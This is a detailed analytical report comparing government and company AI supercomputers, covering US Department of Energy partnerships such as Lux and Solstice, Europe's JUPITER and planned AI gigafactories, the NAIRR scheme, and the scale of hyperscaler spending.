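The day after announcing Lux and Discovery, the U.S. Department of Energy announced a larger project at Argonne, near Chicago. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), describes three stages. Oracle would immediately give researchers access to Nvidia chips in its cloud, the Equinox system would follow in 2026, and a second system, Solstice, would then become the department's largest AI supercomputer.

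The announcement does not specify any sums of money or how the computing time will be divided. NVIDIA says that Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases", so companies probably intend to use part of the system for their own work.

Argonne's Solstice and Equinox machines have moved more slowly than Lux. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* said Equinox would be delivered in the first half of 2026, but at the end of June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". The technology site gentic.news has since described Equinox as "now being stood up", and reports that Solstice will get 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips instead of Blackwells. Both claims are plausible. Installation of Equinox could have started after June, and if nobody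 has begun building Solstice, there is little reason to use 2025 chips in it.

Solstice would be a very different project from Lux. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives its planned power as 200 megawatts, about five times that of Aurora, Argonne's current exascale machine. At $40,000 per chip, the hardware would cost about $4 billion, almost seven times the price of El Capitan. The department has never paid close to that much for one machine. Unless Congress provides much more than usual, the companies would have to cover most of the cost, and they would presumably expect a large share of the computing time in return.

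### How large the machines are

The table compares the new machines with El Capitan and with Colossus 2, the largest company site in November 2026. It uses 8-bit speeds and counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Equinox (planned) | 25,000 | 1.7% |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 3% |
| Solstice (original plan) | 250,000 | 17% |
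| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 100% |

Lux is about 40% faster than Frontier for AI work, with a ninth as many chips. Streiffer had promised about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers. Compared with Frontier, this is true only at Lux's 4-bit speed of 40 exaflop/s. El Capitan is still more than four times as powerful as Lux.

Solstice would be by far the most powerful public AI machine in the United States, but a company data centre was already larger when Solstice was announced. Microsoft's Atlanta site, which started operating that month, had an estimated 370,000 H100-equivalents.

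The Vera Rubin version of Solstice would be considerably more powerful. Nvidia advertises 5,000 exaflop/s for 100,000 Vera Rubin chips and 2,200 exaflop/s for the 110,000 Blackwells originally planned for the two machines, which makes each Vera Rubin chip 2.5 times as fast as a Blackwell. If the same ratio holds at 8 bits, Solstice would have about 625,000 H100-equivalents, around 40% of what Colossus 2 has now. The largest company site has been doubling in size about every seven months, so the gap will probably be wider when Solstice opens.

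### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, a month after the Department of Energy announced the four machines. All four are now part of the mission. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*, the department and its 17 laboratories are to connect their computers, data and experimental facilities into a single system. An AI model might then propose a new material, have an automated laboratory make a sample, and use measurements from an X-ray facility such as Argonne's to choose what to make next.

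*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes the first eight months of the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. Companies and universities take part through a consortium that the department set up in May 2026. By July it had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. That month the department chose the first 278 projects to fund, and the White House put total federal commitments at more than $5 billion. The programme's goals include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid and designing weapons faster. It also aims to have a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that can correct its own errors, in use for research by 2028.

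The programme is meant to draw computing and expertise from companies, but some of the contributions so far are small. Microsoft has promised $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million is engineering and other support. At $5.27 per GPU-hour, the credits would rent about 290 GPUs for the three years. Burt calls the sum "a mere drop in the bucket". Even the government's $5 billion, which has to pay for much more than computers, is less than the $7.7 billion SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026.

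### Federal land for company data centres

The Department of Energy has also offered companies land. In April 2025 it listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for private AI data centres, and in July it chose the first four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. An executive order that month directed federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres and make suitable land available.

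Companies can use the land for data centres only if electricity is available. Some of these sites once enriched uranium or made material for nuclear weapons, which takes a lot of power, so they have transmission lines nearby and room for new power plants. The department suggested that companies could build both the data centre and its power supply.

Leasing federal land to companies for their own data centres departs further from the old model than Lux does. A government laboratory operates Lux and decides who uses it. Under a lease, the company would normally own the chips, run them and choose the customers. The government could collect rent and set conditions in the lease, but it would get computing time only if it negotiated for some.

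### How the department chose the companies

The Department of Energy says it selected Discovery's builders through "a competitive procurement process", but does not say this about Lux, Equinox or Solstice. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Lux the first example of a "new commonsense approach to computing partnerships", and used almost the same words about the Argonne machines.

Competing bids are the main way a government finds out whether a price is fair. Cray had to beat IBM for the Frontier and El Capitan contracts, and the request for proposals gave a price range in advance. When the Department of Energy negotiates with a single chip company, it has no rival bid to compare. A joint investment is even harder to judge than a purchase, because the company may contribute some of its own chips and can value them at list price or at the much lower cost of making them. If AMD contributed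 chips with a list price of $75 million, for example, they might have cost it less than half that to make.

The government also decides which AI chips AMD and Nvidia may export. That gives both companies a reason to please it and makes an award without open competition look worse.

### Are the partnerships a good bargain?

Wright, the model's most prominent supporter, called the deal with Nvidia a "partnership made in heaven", according to Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, have also praised the partnerships. All three lead organisations that benefit from the deals, but they have a reasonable case, because laboratories that wait five years for a machine get chips designed for the needs of five years earlier. The National Academies committee that studied the weapons laboratories' computing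 in 2023 had no stake in Lux and also recommended closer work with chip designers and cloud companies.

Lux supports the claim about speed, but joint investment may not be the reason it was fast. It is a fairly small cluster of chips that AMD was already making, and the Department of Energy could probably have bought one quickly with its own money. Equinox is also a cluster of existing chips under the new partnership model, but it was late.

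The partnership saves less public money than it seems to. If Lux cost $150 million, AMD paid half, and the government gets half of the time, the government pays $75 million for 1.75 million node-hours a year. That is the same price per node-hour as buying a machine half the size. The price would be lower if AMD paid more than half, and higher if it paid less. The advantage is that a research team can occasionally use almost all of a machine that the department would not otherwise have had.

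Scientists could also get less use of the machines if the companies' work takes priority. At Lux the risk is modest, because OLCF controls the machine and has published how it divides the time. The risk is greater at Solstice. If companies provide most of the $4 billion, they will have a strong claim to the busiest hours and the newest chips, and researchers may get only what is left.

The 2023 committee was already worried about dependence on a few suppliers, and the partnerships change that dependence only a little. The Department of Energy now deals with both AMD and Nvidia, so it can still move work from one to the other if it adapts its software. But it would be difficult to replace a partner that had helped pay for a machine and was using half of it.

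### Owner, customer, host or partner

The government's role varies by project. It is buying Discovery and will almost certainly own it, as it owns Frontier. It is a customer when its researchers use Oracle's cloud, and it would be a landlord if a company built a data centre on its land.

The word "partnership" fits Lux fairly well, since the government and AMD both paid for it and both use it. The government is the senior partner because it operates the machine, controls access and probably owns the hardware, while AMD is partly an investor and partly a paying user. It is therefore still reasonable to call Lux a government supercomputer.

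That would be harder to justify for Solstice. The government will host it, and if the usual arrangement at Argonne applies, the laboratory will operate it too. But the companies may well pay for most of it, own it and use much of its time. TribLive reports that the department intends the partnership behind the AMD machines to be the first of many. If later partnerships produce machines closer in size to Solstice than to Lux, the government will get access to much larger machines than it could afford alone, but it will have less say over how they are used.

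## Public computing for researchers and smaller firms in Europe and the United States

A national laboratory can offer AMD or Nvidia a building, a power supply and a prestigious customer, but university departments and ten-person companies have nothing comparable. Their access to large AI machines depends on what they can afford and what governments and companies choose to give them.

Universities used to build most of the largest AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, covers 650 notable models and counts a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter among its peers. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large-scale models in 2012 and about 10% in 2023. Teams from industry alone produced around 81% in 2022. The gap may be smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories pay for large training runs.

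By 2024 companies were producing nearly 90% of notable models, and Epoch AI found none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). This result is worse for universities than it looks, because the newer count covers notable models of every size, and universities ought to do better on it than on a count of only the largest models.

Plenty of good research needs little computing, and companies have scaled up many ideas that academics first tried on small machines. But a researcher who wants to know how a large model changes during training has to train one or persuade a company to share its training records.

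### What academics can use

The best evidence on academics' computing resources is an April 2024 survey of AI researchers at universities, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time for their own projects. Most relied on their institution's machines. Very few rented from cloud companies, and 85% had no budget for doing so.

The researchers circulated the survey for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the respondents were not a random sample. People who were short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer, but academics in well-connected online groups probably have better equipment than most. The comparison with companies would change little even if the typical figure were 40 GPUs instead of four. The 6.4 million GPU-hours that Llama-3-70B needed would take about 180 years on four GPUs and 18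 years on 40.

Researchers can also apply for time on a shared university or regional cluster, which typically has a few hundred data-centre GPUs. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes two further routes, both through companies. Some academics and students use a company's internal cluster during a joint project or internship, but they cannot always publish the results. Others pay to send questions to a company's model over the internet, which lets them study the model's answers but not examine its internal numbers or retrain it.

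### JUPITER

Europe's main public answer is JUPITER, its first exascale supercomputer, at the Jülich research centre in the western German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It cost about €500 million, according to the state's science ministry (MKW NRW, 2025). SpaceDaily reports that this sum also covers running the machine for the next few years. Half came from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the European Union and 36 countries buy supercomputers together. The German government and the state each paid a quarter.

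EuroHPC JU owns JUPITER, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates it. The machine has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which joins a central processor to a GPU of the H100's generation. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) gives the machine's AI speed as up to 80 exaflop/s at 8 bits. That figure assumes many of the numbers are zeros, which the chips can skip. Ordinary AI training would get about half that speed.

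EuroHPC JU and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which represents Germany's national centres, jointly decide who gets time on JUPITER. EuroHPC JU controls between 35% and 50% of the time on its older machines, in line with its share of the cost, so it presumably controls half of JUPITER's. The *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets aside up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's time for companies developing AI and up to 25% for AI in science. On JUPITER, those limits would equal about 3,500 chips for companies and 2,900 for scientists using AI. At least 45% of EuroHPC JU's time remains for other work, such as climate simulation. Germany allocates its own half separately.

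Small firms pay nothing for this computing time if they use it for innovation. They apply through the "AI factories", 19 centres attached to Europe's public supercomputers that also offer training and technical help. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood) gives the grant sizes and waiting times. The figures in the last column are for a firm that uses all its hours within one month.

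| Route for companies | GPU-hours | Waiting time | GPUs kept busy for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 2 working days | 7 |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 4 working days | 14 to 68 |
| Large Scale | Over 50,000 | 10 working days after a closing date | Over 68 |

Scientists who want a very large share of a machine go through a peer review that takes six months.

Germany has also run a competition for AI projects on JUPITER. In January 2025 MKW NRW offered about 15 million GPU-hours over one year, around 7% of the machine's capacity. Applications closed in March, but the first winners, ten teams, were not announced until November, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *JUPITER selects first AI projects* (2025). If they share the time equally, each team will get 1.5 million GPU-hours, about a quarter of what was needed to train Llama-3-70B. That is a large allocation for a university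 team, and probably enough to train a useful model from scratch.

TechCentral.ie (2026), citing the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, reports that companies had no access for several months after the opening because of long approval procedures and tendering rules. If a small firm waits half a year for free computing time, a competitor that pays for cloud computing may finish first.

JUPITER's managers can give nearly all of the machine to one team, an advantage that a small grant of cloud time cannot provide. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes an AI model of the atmosphere whose developers had access to about 5,200 of JUPITER's 5,884 nodes, or 20,800 chips. With the whole machine, a team could train a model like Llama-3-70B in about eleven days.

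### The gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Formal bidding for up to seven sites opened on 30 July 2026. The cost is about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was still giving the same total for seven sites in mid-November.

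The table shows the minimum sizes and the EU's maximum payments per site, from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Member states must at least match each EU payment.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
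| Power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU payment, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Only the three large sites must have computing power equivalent to at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which each could reach with about 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some news reports incorrectly said that every site would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

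Only the first phase has firm funding, which comes to €2 billion including the member states' share, or about 7% of the €30 billion. The rest of the EU's money depends on its next long-term budget, which member states have yet to agree (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026).

The EU will also pay no more than 17% of what a consortium spends on computing hardware. To receive the full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to spend about €29 billion on hardware (5 ÷ 0.17), which is nearly the entire budget. Buildings and power equipment will take up a good part of that budget, so the EU will probably pay less than €5 billion unless the sites cost more than planned.

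#### Who would own and run them

Unlike JUPITER, each gigafactory will belong to a consortium of companies, investors and public bodies rather than to EuroHPC JU. The consortium will build the site and pay its running costs, and governments will buy computing time there for five years. EuroHPC JU calls this being an "anchor customer". A consortium that already has a large buyer can borrow more easily.

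Every consortium needs a coordinator under European control, and the organisation that runs the site must be established in the EU. Other members may come from elsewhere, including the United States. A public board must approve major changes of ownership and can block foreign users over security concerns. Lockwood cites a group led by Nokia as a likely bidder. The group wants to build next to an existing public supercomputer in Finland, with Estonia and Latvia as partners.

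The full €10 billion would be a third of the planned total, above the 25% at which Pilz and colleagues class a private machine as mixed. The gigafactories might just qualify as mixed, although the governments would be paying as customers. With only the €2 billion that is firm, they would be classed as private.

#### When they would open

EuroHPC JU first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids in its AI gigafactories call. It later moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December, and on 5 November it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some member states needed more time to find their share of the money. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts the selection in early 2027 and the start of operations within 18 months of selection, so the first sites would open by about autumn 2028. The expansion to full size has to wait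 for the next budget and may then take another year, so 2029 seems the earliest realistic date for it.

#### Seven gigafactories and one company site

Together, the seven gigafactories would have 600,000 H100-equivalents at their minimum full size, about 59% of what Oracle's Abilene site had in November 2026. At opening they would have a total of 220,000, slightly more than xAI's first Colossus had in February 2025. A single large gigafactory at full size would match Colossus as it was in September 2024.

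The real sites may well exceed the minimum. Abilene cost an estimated $31.2 billion, and €30 billion is about $34 billion at the exchange rate of July 2026. If the consortia got as much computing per dollar as Oracle did, they would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The power requirement gives a similar figure, since 930 megawatts at Abilene's 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt would support about 1.15 million. However, EuroHPC JU's definition of power seems to include some cooling, in which case 0.8 million is closer. Europe's seven planned sites would therefore together have roughly as much computing capacity as Abilene, some years after OpenAI got it.

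Epoch AI projects that by mid-2028 Microsoft's Wisconsin site alone will have more than twice the combined minimum power of all seven gigafactories.

The gigafactories could still be useful. A large one would be about four times as powerful as JUPITER, and most European firms want to adapt or run models, which takes far less computing than training a leading one. But the Commission also wants them used to train frontier models, and one or two very large sites would be better for that. Seven sites in at least seven countries make more sense as a way to get many governments to contribute.

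### Sovereignty, demand and American chips

The main argument for the gigafactories is that Europe depends too much on foreign companies. According to a June Commission report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), the five largest cloud providers in the EU were all American, which exposes European data to foreign governments and puts services at risk of interruption. A hospital or tax office whose AI system runs in an American company's cloud has little recourse if a dispute between governments cuts it off. That risk is much smaller if a European company operates the site under European law.

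*AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a set of slides from the Commission's microelectronics staff, puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at around 100%. The gigafactory tender only encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) also criticises the plan because the chips will still come from America. This criticism is fair but not decisive, because a US export ban would not switch off chips that were already installed. The sites could keep running for some years, though they would have trouble getting spare parts and new generations of chips. The gigafactories would therefore protect Europe better against an interruption of service than against a long trade conflict.

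The tender also lets American cloud companies rent large parts of a gigafactory and sell services from it. Most of the sovereignty rules do not apply to those services. EuroHPC JU says such customers can help make a site viable early on. It evidently doubts that European firms alone will fill seven sites.

That doubt seems justified. Few European companies train large models. The best known, Mistral, already has its own data centre near Paris, and McNeil notes that it has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals. European demand for running models will surely grow as more companies adopt AI, but those companies can also buy from Amazon or Microsoft, which have lower costs and a wider range of services. But Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, told *Handelsblatt* that firms like his urgently need more computing power. The governments will also be customers,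 as Verdict reports that eighteen countries have agreed to buy computing time.

Electricity adds to the difficulty, since it can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States and China. A 150-megawatt site running constantly would use 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If American power costs €60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost €80 million to €160 million a year more in Europe. EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost €4 billion to €5 billion, or about €900 million a year if the owners recover the cost over five years. The extra cost of power would add 9% to 18% to that annual figure. A customer who cares about jurisdiction might accept this, unlike one who only wants cheap computing.

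### The National AI Research Resource

The United States has no equivalent of the gigafactories. Its main scheme for academics is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF started as a two-year pilot in January 2024. NAIRR gives researchers and teachers access to resources that others contribute, and does not own a large machine itself.

According to an NSF overview, 13 other federal agencies and 28 non-governmental partners have taken part. Participating companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). Contributions include time on government supercomputers, credits for commercial clouds, datasets and pre-trained models. Credits give a researcher a balance with a cloud company, which deducts the list price of the computing used.

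By September 2026 NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects and reached thousands of students through courses and training. Including teachers, the total is about 900 teams in all 50 states. EuroHPC JU, which has given out computing time since December 2021, had supported 2,334 projects by January 2026, according to Axner (2026). The average award was about 62,000 node-hours, enough to keep seven servers busy for a year. The NSF's totals do not show how much computing a typical NAIRR project received, so it is hard to judge how far the scheme has closed the gap.

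The NAIRR pilot was supposed to end in January 2026. On 1 September the NSF made it permanent and created an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), published by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, gives the award as $35 million over five years.

That is $7 million a year, which pays for running the website, coordinating contributions and training users, not for chips. Even if the centre spent it all on computing, it could rent only about 150 GPUs at the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. NAIRR's size therefore still depends on what agencies and companies contribute each year.

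### Public machines or credits

A public machine that stays busy is much cheaper per hour than renting. If JUPITER's €500 million (about $580 million) pays for five years and researchers keep 80% of the chips working, a GPU-hour costs about $0.70, or about $1.20 if the money pays for only three years. SpaceX's rental price, which probably included a premium, was more than four times the higher figure. Even half that price would be more than twice the higher figure.

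Governments pay nothing for donated cloud credits. Researchers can start using them within days, and can use new chips when the cloud company installs them. JUPITER, by contrast, opened in September 2025 with a generation of chips that dated from 2022, and will keep them for years. A government that gives credits to several hundred small projects also avoids the risk of spending €500 million on a machine that proves unsuitable.

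The drawback is that the company decides how much to give and for how long. It can reduce its contribution when paying customers want the chips, which is when academics will find it hardest to rent elsewhere. Credits also get researchers used to one company's software, so they may spend their next grant with the same company. This is presumably one reason companies contribute.

Credits are least useful for large training runs, because a company is unlikely to lend an academic 20,000 connected GPUs that it could rent to OpenAI or Anthropic. The gigafactories only partly solve this problem, because their operators have to give a public project one undivided block of chips for a very large run only on a "best-efforts" basis and by mutual agreement. A public project that uses JUPITER does not need a commercial tenant's agreement.

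It would make sense to use credits for trying out ideas and public machines for the few projects that need thousands of chips at once. NAIRR already combines the two to some extent, since it includes government supercomputers, and half the computing time on Oak Ridge's Lux goes to public research. But American academics lack a large AI machine on which they have priority. Europe has one, JUPITER, but climate scientists, physicists and start-ups across the continent have to share its 24,000 chips.

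## Why companies overtook governments, and what governments still control

Governments pay for public supercomputers and usually own them. In each company system below, one company owns the hardware, but a different company often uses it.

| Machine | Who pays | Hardware owner | Operator | Users and purpose | Build time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | US government | US government | UT-Battelle | Scientists worldwide; mainly simulation | 3½ years | $600 million |
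| El Capitan | US government | US government | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Weapons laboratories; simulating warheads | 5 years | $600 million |
| JUPITER | EU, Germany, North Rhine-Westphalia | EuroHPC JU | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | European scientists and firms; simulation and AI | 2 years | €500 million |
| LineShine | Chinese public bodies | Probably the Shenzhen centre | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | Scientists; mainly simulation | 3 years | – |
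| Lux | US government and AMD | Probably US government | Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility | Public research, AMD, paying partners; AI | 13 months | $150 million (estimate) |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft, partly from OpenAI's fees | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft; training and inference | – | $7.3 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta; AI for its own products | – | – |
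| Colossus 1 | xAI, then Anthropic through rent | SpaceX | SpaceX | xAI for training, then Anthropic, probably for inference | 4 months (first stage) | $7 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, partly from Anthropic's fees | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic; training and inference | 16 months | $11–39 billion |
| Abilene | Investors, banks and Oracle, repaid from OpenAI's fees | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI; training and inference | 16 months | $31 billion |

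The build times are only roughly comparable. Those for Frontier and El Capitan run from contract to acceptance. Those for New Carlisle and Abilene run from the first land clearing to the first working buildings, and both of these sites kept growing afterwards.

### From governments to companies

The company systems all use mass-produced AI chips and support products that a company sells, but their owners are in different businesses. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sell cloud computing and built their sites largely for a tenant. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and uses Prometheus itself. It is also a large cloud customer, and Epoch AI notes that it signed contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. xAI was not a hyperscaler when it built Colossus, and started renting out computing capacity only later.

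So "from governments to companies" describes the shift in leading AI computing more accurately than "from governments to clouds". The difference matters in practice because a law requiring cloud providers to check their customers, for example, would not cover Meta's use of Prometheus, and would not have covered Colossus while xAI used it only for its own work.

### Why companies pulled ahead

Pilz and colleagues attribute the change mainly to investment. Companies used early AI supercomputers to train models with obvious commercial uses, such as GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. These models attracted investors, and companies used the money to buy larger machines and train better models, which attracted more users. Government supercomputers have no such cycle, because the public benefits of their research do not pay for the next machine.

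Prices support this explanation. The US government's leading machine cost about $200 million in 2019 and $600 million in 2022, and El Capitan cost no more than Frontier. The leading company machine cost about $900 million in June 2024 and $7 billion nine months later. At Frontier's price per unit of 16-bit speed, $7 billion would have bought:

14.4 exaflop/s × ($7 billion ÷ $600 million) ≈ 168 exaflop/s

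Colossus had a computing speed of 198 exaflop/s. Its cost is uncertain, but the difference in spending seems to account for most of the difference in speed.

At first, companies spent in the hope of revenue. OpenAI had hardly anything to sell when Microsoft built its 2020 machine. The revenue has since arrived, at least for the leading developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

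Companies also decide faster. If the US government had decided in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, to build a machine with 200,000 H100-equivalents, and had followed Frontier's timetable, the machine would have opened in mid-2026. By then Prometheus already had 760,000. At that pace, the government would have lost the lead even with a much larger budget.

But a government can be quicker when it buys chips already on sale, as with Lux. El Capitan took five years but did not end up with outdated chips, since each is about as fast as an H100. Slow procurement explains why governments could not respond to ChatGPT in time, but not why El Capitan has only 44,000 chips.

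The companies' buying power in the chip market seems to be more a result of their lead than its cause. The largest buyers get discounts and design their own chips, which helps them stay ahead. But there is little sign that the US government could afford chips it was unable to get. AMD designed a chip for El Capitan and is making a scientific version of its AI chip for Discovery.

Existing sites and staff were useful but not essential. xAI built the largest known data centre in an old factory, although it had no fleet of data centres before then. The national laboratories already had buildings, power supplies and decades of experience, but keeping their staff was harder. Reed and colleagues warned in 2022 that many people were leaving universities and laboratories for companies, where they could test ideas on far more data and hardware.

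An established cloud industry helps explain why most of the leading companies are American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019. By March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in public supercomputing, had only small shares.

### Company spending and public budgets

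*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), compiled after the third-quarter results, lists the 2026 capital expenditure forecasts from four of the hyperscalers. The figure for Oracle, from *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026), is for its financial year ending in May 2027.

| Company | Expected capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
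| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $90–95 billion |
| Total | $810–835 billion |

Congress provided $513 million in the 2026 financial year for "leadership computing", the budget line for the Oak Ridge and Argonne facilities that run Frontier and Aurora. The Department of Energy's budget document *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* gives this figure and lists a request of $490 million for 2027. The five companies plan to spend about 1,600 times the 2026 amount in a year.

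This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the company figures include warehouses and ordinary servers. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. The public figure, on the other hand, leaves out a good deal of government computing:

- The whole programme to which leadership computing belongs received $1.12 billion for 2026.
- Livermore's budget for simulation and computing is between $233 million and $297 million a year in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026).
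- The department has asked for $1.2 billion for 2027 to support Lux, Equinox, Solstice and some quantum computing, according to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*.

These add up to about $2.6 billion. Even if only half of the companies' spending goes to AI, that half is still more than 150 times as much. Adding the budgets at Los Alamos and Sandia would narrow the gap only slightly.

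The $1.2 billion is also far from certain. Zhang explains that it would come from money Congress had already set aside for hydrogen projects. Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the House spending bill gave nothing to the office that would receive the $1.2 billion.

The US government could afford a much larger machine. Colossus cost $7 billion, about 0.1% of the roughly $7 trillion in annual federal spending. Presumably the government has not bought one because the laboratories mainly run simulations, and because companies were building large AI machines anyway.

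### Two early views of the cloud companies

Reed and colleagues predicted much of this in March 2022. They argued that a government buying a $500 million supercomputer every five years had little influence over chip manufacturers, because cloud companies were spending billions every year. Amazon could bargain with Intel and AMD the way Walmart bargains with its suppliers. The Department of Energy's programmes to develop better parts, which cost about $400 million over several years, were small by comparison.

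They thought ordinary suppliers were increasingly unlikely to go on assembling the leading machines from standard parts alone, and concluded that governments needed partnerships with cloud and chip companies, specially designed machines, or both. They also recommended renting from commercial clouds where this suited the work, particularly for large numbers of smaller calculations.

The paper's account of who had influence has held up well. Nvidia has since cut its chips' native 64-bit speed, and the Department of Energy has made AMD, Nvidia and Oracle its partners. LineShine, whose processor the Shenzhen centre designed with Huawei, is the kind of special design the paper described. But the paper was too pessimistic about ordinary purchasing. JUPITER uses standard Nvidia chips, and HPE is building Discovery under a conventional government contract.

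Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2023) considered whether clouds would absorb supercomputing altogether in *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*. They wrote the paper, which covers twelve popular beliefs, to start discussions rather than settle them. Four of the five authors worked at RIKEN, which runs the Fugaku supercomputer, so they had some interest in the survival of public machines.

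They distinguished two trends that people often confuse: supercomputer centres were adopting cloud software, and cloud companies were offering supercomputer performance. Only the second might threaten the centres. Since cloud companies could buy the same hardware as a laboratory, the outcome would depend on cost. Renting suits a small firm that cannot afford a machine, while a large organisation with steady computing work often saves money by owning one.

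Matsuoka and colleagues called the long debate over whether clouds will replace supercomputer centres "inconclusive". They thought clouds could take over completely if hyperscalers made their own hardware so cheaply that no supercomputer centre could compete. They considered this somewhat unlikely, and worried that it would leave some scientific work without suitable 64-bit machines.

Doubts that cloud companies would take over the laboratories' work were justified. Governments still own the exascale machines, and a busy public machine like JUPITER remains much cheaper per hour than a rented one. But 64-bit computing has still suffered, because AI customers changed what Nvidia makes. The cloud companies overtook the laboratories by building much larger machines for different customers.

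### Could the lead return to governments?

The companies cannot keep increasing their spending at the recent rate without outside money. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate before investment) was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

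Suppose a company has $100 of cash flow and spends all of it. A year later its cash flow is $123 and it spends $170, so it must find $47 elsewhere. After two years its cash flow is $151 and it spends $289, so nearly half of the money has to come from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

The third-quarter results roughly fit the projection. Fitzgerald reports that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's and Meta's turned negative earlier than their individual trends implied, though stocks of TPUs for sale and a European fine contributed to Google's shortfall. Amazon's free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

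The companies are not necessarily about to run out of money. All five are profitable, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, raised $85 billion by selling shares. Profits look healthier than cash flow because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If Alphabet pays $60 billion for servers it expects to use for six years, its cash falls by $60 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion each year.

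Forecasters have also underestimated this spending before. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Companies expect to spend even more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest will probably spend a trillion dollars together. That would be only about 37% above their 2026 forecasts, a marked slowdown in growth.

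Investors may not tolerate much more spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Yet it would be difficult for companies to stop spending suddenly. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital expenditure for 2026.

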